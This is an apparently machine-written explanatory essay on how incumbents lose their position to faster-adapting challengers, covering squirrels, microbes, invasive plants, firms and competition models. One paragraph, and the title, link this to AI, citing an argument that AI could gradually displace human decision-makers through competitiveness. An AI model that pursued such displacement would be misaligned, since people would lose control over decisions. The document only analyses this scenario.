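# How incumbents lose to faster-adapting competitors without conflict, and what this suggests about humans and AI

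## What counts as displacement without conflict

Red squirrels reached their widest range in Great Britain around 1900, and that range then shrank, slowly at first and steeply from the 1920s, according to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*. Over the same decades, grey squirrels introduced from North America took over much of that range. They compete with reds for food, and in many places they also carry a virus that kills reds.

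An incumbent is the species, firm, technology or group of people that holds a position before a rival arrives. A challenger is a rival that arrives later and may take over that position. Here, the red squirrel was the incumbent and the grey squirrel was the challenger. Displacement happens when an incumbent loses its position because a challenger does better in the same role. The incumbent need not die out, and red squirrels still live in parts of Scotland. When one competitor does disappear because another uses the same limited resource more effectively, ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

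*Effects of the removal or reduction in density of the malaria mosquito* defines competitive displacement as occurring in a stable environment, where the stronger competitor comes to dominate. This describes smooth displacement, in which the incumbent loses share steadily, without abrupt losses, and the process needs no outside shock. Many real replacements include a crisis, meaning a short period of abrupt loss, which makes it hard to tell how much of the loss the rival caused.

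### Competition and other ways to lose a position

In ecology, two species that eat the same seeds compete only when seeds are scarce. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* describes two forms of competition in ants. In exploitative competition, one species finds and uses the resource sooner, leaving less for the other, and the two may never meet. In interference competition, one species keeps the other away from the resource by attacking it or holding a territory. Ants whose build and habits suit them to driving rivals off food tend to be worse at finding it, and this trade-off helps different species coexist. Firms compete in both ways too. Winning customers with lower prices is closer to exploitative competition, while tying up every supplier with exclusive contracts is closer to interference competition.

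Several processes other than competition can also end with a challenger replacing an incumbent. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) warns against assuming competition whenever two species with similar habits meet and one declines. Many invading crustaceans kill and eat the native ones. The harlequin ladybird has reduced native ladybirds in Europe and the Americas, but it is unclear whether it mainly takes their food or eats them. A challenger may also harm an incumbent through disease alone, by bringing a parasite that it tolerates and the incumbent does not. In apparent competition, one species harms another by increasing the numbers of an enemy they share.

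Among people, the list also includes conquest, where the newcomer takes the position by force, and legal exclusion, where a rule decides who may compete and how. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015, MIT Sloan Management Review) gives two examples of such rules. American airlines could not compete with each other on price until 1978, and the American Bar Association still restricted how many hours of online teaching an accredited law school could offer when the article appeared. An incumbent under such a rule may lose to a challenger whose product is no better but who faces fewer restrictions.

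"Without conflict" is a matter of degree, because few cases fit neatly into one of these categories. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* cites modelling in which grey squirrels replace reds up to 25 times faster where the greys carry the virus. Yet greys also cause reds to decline on the European mainland, where the virus is absent, according to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* (though in Italy greys do pass on a parasitic worm). Nobody attacked the local butchers whom the big American meatpackers put out of business in the 19th century, but a war helped the meatpackers grow. The historians whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed pointed to the Union Army's demand for beef during the Civil War, along with the growth of the railways, the economies of scale of a "disassembly line", and townspeople who wanted foul-smelling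 slaughterhouses closed.

Displacement can require both peaceful competition and violence, as a laboratory experiment shows. In *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*, Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues (2025) introduced a second strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into cultures where another strain had been growing for eight hours. They varied whether the newcomer had a private food supply and whether it had a toxin, colicin E2, which kills competing bacteria. The private food was sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that they had engineered the resident strain to be unable to use. Without the private food, the newcomer failed to establish itself, with or without the toxin. With the food but not the toxin, it coexisted with the resident. It displaced the resident only when it had both.

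The mathematical model behind the experiment explains the order of events. A rare strain can invade only if its growth rate on arrival, λ, exceeds the rate δ at which the system dilutes it away. A toxin slows the other strain's growth without raising λ, and a handful of cells cannot make enough of it to matter. The newcomer therefore has to establish itself by feeding, and the toxin takes effect once its numbers have grown. In simulations, the toxin-producing strain also won without any private food, provided it arrived in large enough numbers. The resident's protection against small numbers of the same strain was therefore an incumbency advantage, which comes from already holding the position and works even against a rival that would win from an equal start.

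The experiment does not show that displacement always requires a weapon. The two strains were nearly identical apart from the traits the team had altered, so neither was much better at using the food they shared. A challenger that used the food better might not need to poison its rival. The more of the incumbent's loss that would have occurred without killing, force or a legal barrier, the better a case fits the label "displacement without conflict".

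### How a crisis can relate to a displacement

A crisis can cause a displacement, hasten it, delay it or result from it. Telling these apart requires knowing how shares were changing before the crisis and how they changed afterward.

If the crisis caused the displacement, the incumbent's share is steady beforehand, drops during the crisis and does not recover when conditions return to normal. In similar places that escaped the crisis, the incumbent keeps its position. Haubrock and colleagues note that disturbance reduces populations and opens niches. A challenger can sometimes settle in these niches when it could not have established itself otherwise. But a steady share beforehand is weaker evidence than it looks, because many challengers go through a lag phase in which they are present but still rare and have little visible effect. A crisis at the end of a lag phase will look like the cause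 of a displacement that would have happened anyway.

A crisis of that kind has brought the displacement forward. The sign is a challenger's share that was already rising, jumps during the shock and then stays above its old trend for some time afterward. Online shopping's share of spending jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic but, on average, later fell back almost to its old trend. In *Back to Trend*, Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022) fitted a trend line to the online share of Mastercard spending in 47 economies during 2018 and 2019 and compared later months with it. At its peak the share stood, on average, 57 percent above its 2019 level. By April 2023 it was still 16 percent above that level, but this was only 1 percentage point more than the old trend predicted. Two years is a short base for a trend, and the average hides a few economies, such as Croatia and Bahrain, that stayed well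 above their trend lines. Even so, the results show that data ending in the middle of 2020 would have been misleading.

Delayed displacement shows a different pattern, with too few losses during the crisis and too many afterwards. When the French economy shrank by 2.9 percent in 2009, the number of firms filing for bankruptcy rose by 14 percent. Cros, Epaulard and Martin (2021) report in *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?* that filings fell by 36 percent in 2020. They attribute the fall mainly to the government money that kept firms supplied with cash. The French Treasury's *Business Failures in France during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2022) gives the same explanation and adds that the support helped the smallest companies the most.

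Cros and colleagues estimated the probability of bankruptcy separately for each year and found that the same weaknesses were associated with failure in 2020 as in 2019, chiefly low productivity, high debt and little cash. The support had reduced the number of failures without changing which kinds of firms failed. They therefore expected any later rise in failures to consist mostly of firms that would otherwise have failed in 2020. Such a rise would mean that the losses had only been delayed, whereas if filings returned to normal and stayed there, the support had saved those firms for good. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for losses that existing conditions have already made unavoidable but that have not yet happened. The French figures cover all business failures, including many firms that were not losing to a particular competitor, so the figures illustrate delay better than displacement.

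Sometimes the displacement causes the crisis. In East African savannas, the whistling thorn, a small acacia, feeds and shelters native ants, which defend it against browsing animals. Haubrock and colleagues describe how the invasive big-headed ant displaces the native ants but does not defend the trees effectively, and the damage spreads through the ecosystem. This sequence can be recognized because the incumbent declines before the wider damage begins, no outside shock is apparent, and the damage appears only where the challenger has arrived. The same can happen to a company when its sales shrink gradually but it still has the obligations it took on when it was larger.

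### Share, role and the way back

"Displaced" can mean several things, and figures from different fields often measure different ones. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, recalls that the biggest difficulty in his survey with Baatartogtokh was deciding whether a firm had to fail, lose market share, or stop leading its industry to count as "disrupted". They settled on the loss of substantial market share.

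Loss of share is the mildest outcome. An incumbent with a falling share may still hold a majority, and its sales may grow if the market grows faster than its share falls. The decline may stop once the incumbent reaches a refuge, meaning a part of the market, habitat or range of tasks where it still does better than the challenger.

Loss of the role is more serious. The challenger now does the job, even if the incumbent survives in another business. Survival is therefore a poor measure of this loss. Digital imaging took the role of film away from both Kodak and Fujifilm, but only Kodak ended up in bankruptcy proceedings. Kodak fought for the new market and was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of sales, but its digital business was too small to support its old obligations. Fujifilm applied its knowledge of chemistry to other products, such as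 coatings for flat-panel displays. When King wrote, Fujifilm was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras made up about five percent of it.

The hardest loss to see is an incumbent's loss of the ability to take its role back. An incumbent that still has this ability will recover if the challenger goes away, which ecologists call competitive release. *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?* (Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of this by MacDougall and Turkington in the Garry oak meadows of south-western Canada, where introduced plants make up 80 to 90 percent of the biomass. For three years, they mowed or weeded out the two dominant introduced grasses, but the native plants did not regain their dominance, and almost half of the resident species either showed no change or declined. When the experimenters sowed native seed, a few seedlings survived even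 under heavy cover of introduced plants, and more survived where the dominant grasses were gone. The meadows could still support native plants, but hardly any of the seed they needed to return was arriving on its own. Similarly, a firm that has sold its factories and let its engineers go would struggle to regain its role even if its competitor disappeared.

### Two traps in reasoning from cases

Clayton Christensen based his theory of disruptive innovation on cases that are famous because the incumbent lost. The theory holds, roughly, that well-run incumbents improve their products beyond what customers need and fail to respond to a simpler, cheaper rival, even though they could. King and Baatartogtokh asked experts on the industries concerned about 77 examples from Christensen's own books. In 29 (38 percent), the experts did not think a new technology had displaced the incumbents. Only seven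 (9 percent) showed all four elements of the theory.

These are expert opinions, and some are surely mistaken. But as King points out, the sample was not random and, if anything, favoured the theory, which makes the poor fit more telling. The other 62 percent is also not a reliable estimate of how often incumbents lose, because an advocate compiled the list to illustrate defeat. Estimating that rate would require a list of challengers drawn up before the results were known, including those that later failed. Such a list would include ultrasound, which Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor expected in 2003 to displace radiation imaging, but which ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care. It would also include the 1.8-inch disk drive, which Christensen thought would overtake larger formats, but which manufacturers have stopped making.

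A rival's rise can also coincide with an incumbent's decline without causing it. Ecologists distinguish between drivers, invaders that push native species out, and passengers, invaders that fill space emptied by some other change. Didham and colleagues stress that observation alone cannot distinguish them, because both end in a landscape full of invaders. In the garry oak meadows, people had destroyed all but 1 to 5 percent of the original habitat and had long suppressed fires, and the weeding experiment suggested that the introduced grasses were mostly passengers. Red squirrels almost vanished from Scotland in the 18th century, when there were no grey squirrels there. Historians of the species point to woodland clearance, a colder climate and possibly disease.

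Mediterranean grasses now dominate California's grasslands, and a field experiment makes a strong case that cattle caused much of the displacement blamed on the grasses. HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010), in *California annual grass invaders*, sowed six of these grasses alongside five native annuals, in plots with and without a fence to keep cattle out. Native and introduced species were equally abundant in the fenced plots, but the introduced species dominated overwhelmingly where cattle grazed. The two groups also did not differ in how far they drew down nitrogen, light and other resources when growing alone, a standard measure of competitive ability. The experiment covered only one pasture and one growing season, so it cannot settle the history of the whole state.

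Invaders often fall somewhere between driver and passenger. Didham and colleagues cite a gecko in Hawaii that outcompeted a native gecko for insects, but only where human changes to the habitat had caused the insects to gather in clumps. They also note that if an invader has pushed an ecosystem into a new stable state, removing it will not bring the natives back, so a driver will look like a passenger in a removal experiment. One remedy is to test the effect of adding the invader as well as removing it. Bieberich, Müller and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invasive Impatiens glandulifera*, removing an invasive riverside plant from some plots and planting it in others.

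Researchers cannot run an experiment that removes a competitor from the 19th-century meat trade. For firms, technologies and fossils, the next best method is to compare places where the challenger arrived with places where it did not, or places that went through the same outside change with places that did not.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could displace people in a similar way, replacing them in most social functions by being more competitive, without any coordinated attempt to seize power. The incumbent would then be the human decision-maker, meaning a person whose judgement settles an outcome rather than someone who formally approves what a system has chosen.

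## Mathematical models of one competitor replacing another

The simplest model of displacement follows a single number, the challenger's share x of everything the two rivals hold between them. The share changes at the rate

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

where s is the challenger's growth advantage, meaning its growth rate minus the incumbent's. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, derive this equation for two strains of microbe growing together. It holds however the strains compete, because competition enters only through s. If s stays constant, the solution is

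x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)]·exp(st)

where x₀ is the share at the start and t is the time since then. The left-hand side is the challenger's odds, so a share of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The odds grow by the same percentage every year, like money in a savings account. The share itself traces an S-shaped logistic curve, which Fisher and Pry also fitted to industrial products.

### Why a constant advantage looks slow and then sudden

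Suppose a challenger starts with a 1 percent share and has an advantage of 0.2 a year. To reach 10 percent, its odds have to rise 11-fold, from 1:99 to 1:9, which takes ln(11)/0.2, or about 12 years. It reaches 50 percent about 23 years after the start. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 years.

In this example, the odds rise by a constant 22 percent every year, but the challenger gains about 0.2 percentage points of share in its first year and about 5 points in the year when it passes the halfway mark. The share grows fastest in the middle because there are few challengers to multiply early on and few incumbents left to replace near the end.

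The incumbent's own sales figures are even more misleading. Its sales grow more slowly than the whole market by s·x, which is 0.2 percentage points a year at the start and 18 percentage points a year once the challenger holds 90 percent of the market. If the market grows by 5 percent a year, the incumbent's sales keep rising until the challenger has a quarter of the market, more than 17 years after it arrived.

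Plotting the logarithm of the odds removes the illusion, because a constant advantage then appears as a straight line with slope s. In principle, the slope is as visible at 1 percent as at 50 percent, but small shares are hard to measure accurately. Recording 1.2 percent when the true figure is 1 percent shifts the log-odds by 0.18, nearly a year's growth in this example.

*On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) shows that in a crowded environment, the type that grows faster at first keeps a constant advantage, s, only if it can also sustain a larger population. If both types have the same maximum population, s shrinks to zero as the environment fills up, and the displacement stalls with both still present. Similarly, a company whose only advantage is opening shops quickly would stop displacing its competitors once the market stopped growing.

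A good fit to the logistic curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fink and Manhart show that the logistic equation is the first approximation to many other processes, because a share has to stop changing at 0 and at 100 percent. So many kinds of replacement will look roughly logistic, including some in which the advantage changes.

### Four outcomes of competition

In the share equation, a challenger with a positive, constant s always wins in the end. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations in the 1920s and 1930s that also allow for failed invasions and for lasting coexistence. Let I be the number of incumbents and C the number of challengers, each as a fraction of the number that the environment could support if that species lived there alone. Then

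dI/dt = r·I·(1 − I − aC)

dC/dt = q·C·(1 − C − bI)

Here r and q are the two species' maximum growth rates. The coefficient a measures how strongly challengers hold back the incumbent, compared with how strongly the incumbent holds itself back. The coefficient b measures how strongly incumbents hold back the challenger.

When a few challengers arrive in a place full of incumbents, I is 1 and C is almost 0. The challengers' growth rate is then q(1 − b), which is positive only if b is less than 1. Similarly, a few incumbents can grow in a place full of challengers only if a is less than 1. The outcome therefore depends on whether a and b are each less than 1, which gives four cases.

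| Effect of challenger on incumbent | Effect of incumbent on challenger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a > 1 | b < 1 | The challenger wins |
| a < 1 | b > 1 | The incumbent wins |
| a < 1 | b < 1 | Both persist |
| a > 1 | b > 1 | The winner depends on starting numbers |

Two species can coexist only if each limits its own growth more than its rival's, for example because they eat partly different foods. If they live on exactly the same resource, this condition cannot be met. *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes a version of the equations for that situation, which modellers have also applied to competing technologies. In that version a always equals 1/b, so unless the rivals are exactly matched, one coefficient is above 1, the other is below 1, and one rival must lose.

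The growth rates r and q do not appear in the table. Faster growth speeds up displacement but does not affect whether it happens, except in the last case, where it changes the starting numbers a challenger needs.

Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, put estimates for red and grey squirrels into equations of this kind and, in one version, left out the virus that kills reds. They varied how well the habitat suited reds, measured by the number of reds it could support without greys as a percentage of the number of greys it could support without reds. At 80 percent, their values give a = 0.41 and b = 0.32, so both species persist. For every 100 greys the habitat could support without reds, there are then 54 reds and 78 greys. At 70 percent, the number of reds falls to 25. Below about 62 percent, a rises above 1 and the greys replace the reds through competition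 alone.

The 62 percent figure depends on the modellers' choices, including an assumption that greys put no pressure on reds where the habitat suits both equally well. Roberts and Heesterbeek call the system a toy ecosystem. Still, the example shows how an incumbent can lose its position even if neither it nor its rival changes. Foresters could push a wood past the limit by gradually replanting it with trees whose seeds suit reds less well.

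### Thresholds, and why reversal is harder than prevention

When a and b are both above 1, each species can keep the other out once it is established. Ecologists call this a priority effect, and it is incumbency advantage in its purest form. Suppose that a = 1.5, b = 1.2 and the two growth rates are equal. The challenger is the stronger competitor, since it does more harm than it suffers. Yet a few challengers arriving among many incumbents will die out. The tipping point lies where

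C/I = (b − 1)/(a − 1) = 0.4

which corresponds to a challenger share of about 29 percent. Below that share, the challenger dwindles to nothing, and above it, the challenger takes everything. The toxin-producing gut bacteria in Bakkeren and colleagues' simulations faced a threshold of this kind.

Suppose something weakens the incumbent's suppression of challengers, so that b falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Even a handful of challengers can then take over. Once they have, returning b to 1.2 does not bring the incumbent back, because the incumbent is now rare and can grow from small numbers only if a falls from 1.5 to below 1. Otherwise, something else must cut the challenger's share from 100 percent to below 29 percent. Preventing the takeover would have required only keeping b above 1 and the challenger's share below 29 percent. Because of this dependence on past conditions, called hysteresis, a temporary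 crisis can permanently displace the incumbent.

*Bistable Dynamics and Complete Classifications of A Seasonal Competition Model* (2026) finds a region of this kind, where starting numbers determine the winner, in a model of two competing mosquitoes, *Aedes aegypti* and *Aedes albopictus*. Under some conditions, increasing control measures against one species moves the system through this region before the winner changes. Easing those measures enough to return to the region would leave the new winner in place.

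When competitors are spread across space, a challenger faces a different kind of threshold. In Lequin, Biroli and Scalliet's *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (2026), the challenger starts as a circular patch surrounded by incumbents and spreads only if the patch exceeds a critical radius. In two dimensions, that radius is roughly D/c, where D measures how readily individuals disperse and c is the speed at which a straight front between the two species would advance. The edge of a smaller patch curves more sharply, which slows its advance, and below the critical radius the edge moves inward.

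A patch that starts below the critical size can still grow past it by chance. For small patches, Lequin and colleagues find that the logarithm of the probability of success is roughly proportional to −(a + b − 2)/(a − b). With a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, the fraction is 2.3. With a = 2.5 and b = 2.2, the challenger's lead, a − b, is still 0.3, but the fraction is 9, so success is far less likely. A small lead helps less when the two species harm each other more, because few individuals of either survive along the front and the front hardly moves.

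Priority effects also occur in living organisms. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested pairs of nectar yeasts under several conditions. They found that neither yeast could invade the other in 13 of 32 combinations, although only six of the 13 were statistically clear. Priority effects were more common where the two yeasts were more evenly matched. In the equations, too, incumbency protects against a somewhat better rival but not a much better one, because b falls below 1 when the rival is much better.

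### When outside supply breaks a trade-off

Most natural communities contain many competing species, and ecologists often explain their coexistence with a trade-off. Plants that are good at holding ground tend to spread poorly, so weaker competitors survive by reaching empty places first. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) examines what happens when people free one species from this trade-off.

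Their model divides a landscape into small sites and ranks the species from the best competitor to the worst. A better competitor can take over a site that a worse one occupies, but never the other way round. The fraction pᵢ of sites that species i occupies changes according to

dpᵢ/dt = (cᵢpᵢ + hᵢ)·(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ) − [mᵢ + Σ(cⱼpⱼ + hⱼ)]·pᵢ

where the sum covers all the species j that are better competitors than i. The first part of the equation describes gains. Seeds come from the species' own plants at rate cᵢpᵢ and from outside at rate hᵢ, and they succeed on sites that are empty or in the hands of weaker species. The second part describes losses, through death at rate mᵢ and through takeovers by stronger species.

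In an undisturbed community, h is zero and a rare species produces few seeds. A supply of seeds from outside does not depend on how well the species is doing in the wild. In Florida, for example, stormwater carries Mexican petunia seeds from gardens into nearby floodplain forests, where the plant forms dense stands that displace native species. A company whose investors cover its losses can similarly keep entering markets even when its own sales could not fund the expansion.

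A two-species version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Both species die at a rate of 0.05, and the better competitor colonises at a rate of 0.1. Alone, the better competitor settles on half of the sites. The weaker species then needs a colonising rate above 0.2 to survive, and at a rate of 0.3 it holds a sixth of the sites. If the better competitor also receives an outside supply of 0.025, it spreads to 64 percent of the sites, and the weaker species would need a rate of 0.39 to survive. Its rate is still 0.3, so it will eventually disappear.

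Catford and colleagues ran the full model with 20 species, ranked by competitive ability. All 20 coexisted until the modellers gave the tenth-ranked species, the "invader", an outside supply of seed. When that supply was enough to colonise 2.5 percent of the sites in an empty plot, three other species eventually died out. At 5 percent, five did, and at 10 percent, seven did. The nine better competitors were unaffected, because a weaker species in the model can't take anything from a stronger one. The species most at risk ranked just below the invader and colonised new sites about as well as it did.

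Other changes can also free a species from the trade-off. Plants often leave their diseases behind when people move them to another continent, and lowering the invader's death rate in the model also caused extinctions. When all 20 species had a higher death rate, to imitate fires, storms or trampling, the invader's outside supply generally caused more extinctions, and caused them faster. Disturbance alone also removed species, especially the best competitors, because they recolonise slowly. A crisis and a challenger together can therefore eliminate an incumbent that would have survived either one alone.

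The model may exaggerate how fragile real communities are. Catford and colleagues had to generate 500 million random communities to find 250 in which all 20 species could coexist. Communities that need such a precise combination of species might be unusually easy to disrupt. Real plants also differ in ways the model omits, such as rooting depth and season of growth, and most introduced species never become dominant.

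### Extinction debt

The weaker species in the two-species example dies out slowly. With a death rate of 0.05, a plant that no competitor removes lives for 20 time units on average. A hundred time units after the outside supply begins, the weaker species still holds about 0.4 percent of the sites, so a thorough survey would find both species. It takes roughly 270 time units to fall below 0.01 percent of its original abundance, the level at which Catford and colleagues count a species as extinct. Throughout that period the landscape has an extinction debt, because it contains two species under conditions that can support only one.

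In the equations, the weaker plants would recover if the outside supply stopped while some of them survived. In reality, a few bad seasons might wipe out so small a population before it could recover.

The term "extinction debt" comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), which applied a similar model to the loss of land rather than the arrival of a rival. The model predicts that the best competitor will die out first because it is also the poorest coloniser. If a fraction D of the sites is destroyed at random, the best competitor can persist only if c₁(1 − D) is greater than its death rate. If it originally held 20 percent of the sites, it will eventually die out once 20 percent of the landscape is destroyed, even if it still looks abundant in the remaining fragments.

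Larger populations take longer to disappear. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) compiles data on extinctions after habitat loss and estimates how long half of the expected extinctions took. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this half-life rose roughly with the square root of the number of individuals per species before the habitat was lost, so with four times as many individuals, it was about twice as long.

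A species that retreats to a refuge can still go extinct. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) combined field measurements from a Californian landscape with a model of whether scattered populations can persist. European grasses had shrunk the patches where native plants still did better, so the native plants produced fewer seeds and more of their local populations died out. The grasses had also made it harder for seeds to cross the ground between patches and replace those populations. Even where the model predicted extinction, it could take hundreds of years.

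This makes the theory hard to test. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found no case in which a native plant species had gone completely extinct solely because of introduced plants. Either a large extinction debt or no debt at all would explain that finding, and waiting for extinctions cannot show which is right within a human lifetime. A better test is whether the incumbent's remaining populations replace themselves under present conditions. Downey and Richardson accordingly place the first threshold on the way to extinction at the point where losses exceed births and new arrivals.

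### What changes if the competitors adapt

These models all keep the competitors' relative abilities fixed. The constant-s curve allows both sides to improve, but only if the gap between them stays the same. The Lotka–Volterra equations fix a and b, so the incumbent cannot learn to avoid or resist its rival. Catford's model fixes each species' competitive rank, as well as its colonising and death rates except where the modellers change them. Catford and colleagues note that prehistoric invasions were slower, which gave local predators, diseases and competitors time to adapt before the newcomer displaced anything.

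Adaptation by the incumbent can decide the outcome. *Character displacement or priority effects* describes a model in which the first species to arrive evolves alone until a second one arrives. For some parameter values, the second species coexists with the first if it arrives at time 25 but goes extinct if it arrives at time 50.

An improving challenger has the opposite effect. If its advantage starts at s₀ and grows by k each year, its log-odds rise by s₀t + kt²/2 over t years instead of by st. The table below compares the earlier example with two challengers whose advantage grows by 0.02 a year, one starting with the same advantage of 0.2 and the other with a disadvantage of 0.1. All three begin with a 1 percent share.

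| | Constant advantage of 0.2 | Starts at 0.2 and grows | Starts at −0.1 and grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to reach 10% | 12 | 8 | 21 |
| Years to reach 50% | 23 | 14 | 27 |
| Years to reach 90% | 34 | 18 | 32 |
| Years from 10% to 90% | 22 | 9–10 | 10 |

The challenger that starts behind loses share for five years and only returns to its initial 1 percent after ten, so it would look like a failure at that point. It later goes from 10 to 90 percent in less than half the time that the challenger with a constant advantage needs. A forecast that assumes a constant advantage s will therefore predict too slow a replacement when the challenger's advantage keeps growing, as that of AI systems might.

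However, advantages do not usually grow at a constant rate. In one laboratory experiment, *E. coli* bacteria have been evolving for tens of thousands of generations. According to *FREQ-Seq2*, their advantage over their ancestors keeps increasing, but more and more slowly, following a power law. A model in the paper reproduces this pattern by assuming that successive mutations bring diminishing returns.

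When incumbency protects the incumbent, a challenger's gradual improvement can go unnoticed until the protection fails. In the earlier example with a = 1.5, b falls slowly if the challenger gets better at coping with the incumbent. The challenger needs a 29 percent share to take over at b = 1.2, 17 percent at 1.1, 9 percent at 1.05, and only a few individuals below 1. Challengers that arrived with a 5 percent share would fail at the first three values and succeed once b was below 1, so a record of failed attempts is a poor guide to how close the next one is to succeeding.

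## Laboratory and garden experiments on competition

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested the Lotka–Volterra equations on living animals. In one experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he put 20 individuals each of *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, two single-celled animals that eat bacteria, into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. Other tubes held one species alone. Every day for 25 days, he counted the animals in a tenth of each culture and discarded them, spun the tube so that the remaining animals sank, and replaced the liquid with fresh solution containing a fixed dose of bacteria. Because *P. aurelia* is much smaller, he compared the populations by total volume rather than by number.

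In a later series with less food and better-controlled chemistry, *P. aurelia* grown alone multiplied faster than *P. caudatum* grown alone and levelled off at 105 units of volume, against 64. When they shared a tube, both grew for five days, and *P. caudatum* at first did slightly better than it had alone. On the fifth day *P. aurelia* was at about 65 units and *P. caudatum* at about 25. Gause calculated from the amount each species ate that together they were now using all the food. After that, one could grow only by taking food from the other, and *P. caudatum* declined until *P. aurelia* had completely displaced it.

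Gause traced this second stage to the daily sampling, which removed a tenth of the animals. Each removal freed some food, and *P. aurelia* took more than its share because it multiplied faster. Gause roughly estimated that each species limited the other's growth as much as its own, so a and b in the Lotka–Volterra equations were both 1. Without the removals, neither species would have had an advantage. Growth rates can therefore decide the winner after all when something keeps removing both competitors. Similarly, a firm that is better at winning new customers gains market share only as fast as customers reconsider their supplier.

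Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, fitted the equations to Gause's original data and found a close match over time. But *P. aurelia* was not the better competitor under all conditions. The bacterium that Gause supplied as food gave off waste that harmed *P. caudatum*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, reported that without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. The winner depended on whether quick feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

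Some pairs of species coexisted. Gause reports in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) that *P. aurelia* and a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, formed a stable mixture when the food included yeast. *P. aurelia* was better at eating the bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* was better at eating the yeast that settled on the bottom. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but each had a refuge where it fed better than the other. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, shows that *P. caudatum*, which lost to *P. aurelia*, also survived alongside *P. bursaria*.

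### Flour beetles and unpredictable winners

Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, studied two species of flour beetle for 20 years, the red flour beetle (*Tribolium castaneum*) and the confused flour beetle (*Tribolium confusum*). In the 1950s, he varied the climate in their vials. The red flour beetle always won in hot, moist conditions, and the confused flour beetle always won in cold, dry ones. In intermediate climates, either species could win, even in vials that Park had set up identically.

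One possible reason is that the beetles differed from vial to vial, even when their numbers were the same. *The Effect of Coexistence on Competitive Outcome in Tribolium castaneum and T. confusum* describes a test with ten mixed communities and ten pairs of populations that had lived apart, with 15 replicates of each community. The researchers varied only whether the two species had lived together or apart beforehand, yet the lineages came to differ greatly in which species won and how long the loser lasted. Natural selection and random genetic drift had changed the competitors before the contest.

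The starting numbers also affected which species won, as in the case where a and b are both above 1. In *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) re-examined Park's last experiment. It combined 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 adults of one species with each of those numbers of the other. One species died out in 24 of the 25 mixed vials. In the remaining vial, which began with four red and 32 confused flour beetles, both species were still alive when the experiment ended after 960 days, or more than 30 generations. In a vial that started with the same ratio, eight red to 64 confused, the red flour beetles had died out by day 510.

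In the vial where red flour beetles survived, fewer than ten adults remained by day 270, against more than 100 of the rival species. The red flour beetle population then held steady for nearly a year while the rival declined. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that heavy cannibalism between the species can synchronise their life cycles, so that fewer eggs and pupae are present when there are many adults and larvae to eat them. Their model can produce lasting coexistence this way, but they did not fit it statistically to Park's data, and a single vial is weak evidence.

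The cannibalism also makes these experiments a poor example of peaceful competition. Both species eat each other's eggs and pupae. *Interspecific Chemical Competition Between Tribolium castaneum and Tribolium confusum* (Bullock, Legault and Melbourne, 2020) notes that the beetles also release chemicals that affect each other's reproduction and development.

### When the less fit lineage wins

A challenger that adapts faster may be losing when observers first measure it. The most direct test comes from the long-running *E. coli* experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which researchers regularly freeze samples that they can later revive. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population, when several lineages with different beneficial mutations were competing.

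The team already knew from later samples which lineage would take over. Its members carried particular mutations in the gene *topA* and the *rbs* group of genes, and these mutations had spread to the whole population by generation 1,500. The team picked two clones of this type, the "eventual winners", and two from lineages that later died out, the "eventual losers". Both groups descended from the same ancestor and had been evolving for equally long, so neither was an incumbent in the usual sense.

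To measure fitness, the researchers grew each clone together with the ancestor and compared how fast the two multiplied. All four clones were 13 to 23 percent fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. Direct contests between the clones confirmed this ranking. The researchers found no sign that either type did better when it was rare, which might have kept both alive. If the eventual losers had kept a constant advantage s, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

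The winners might simply have been lucky, acquiring an unusually good mutation just in time. To test this, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original population. If luck were the whole explanation, the winners' descendants should have had no consistent lead over the losers'.

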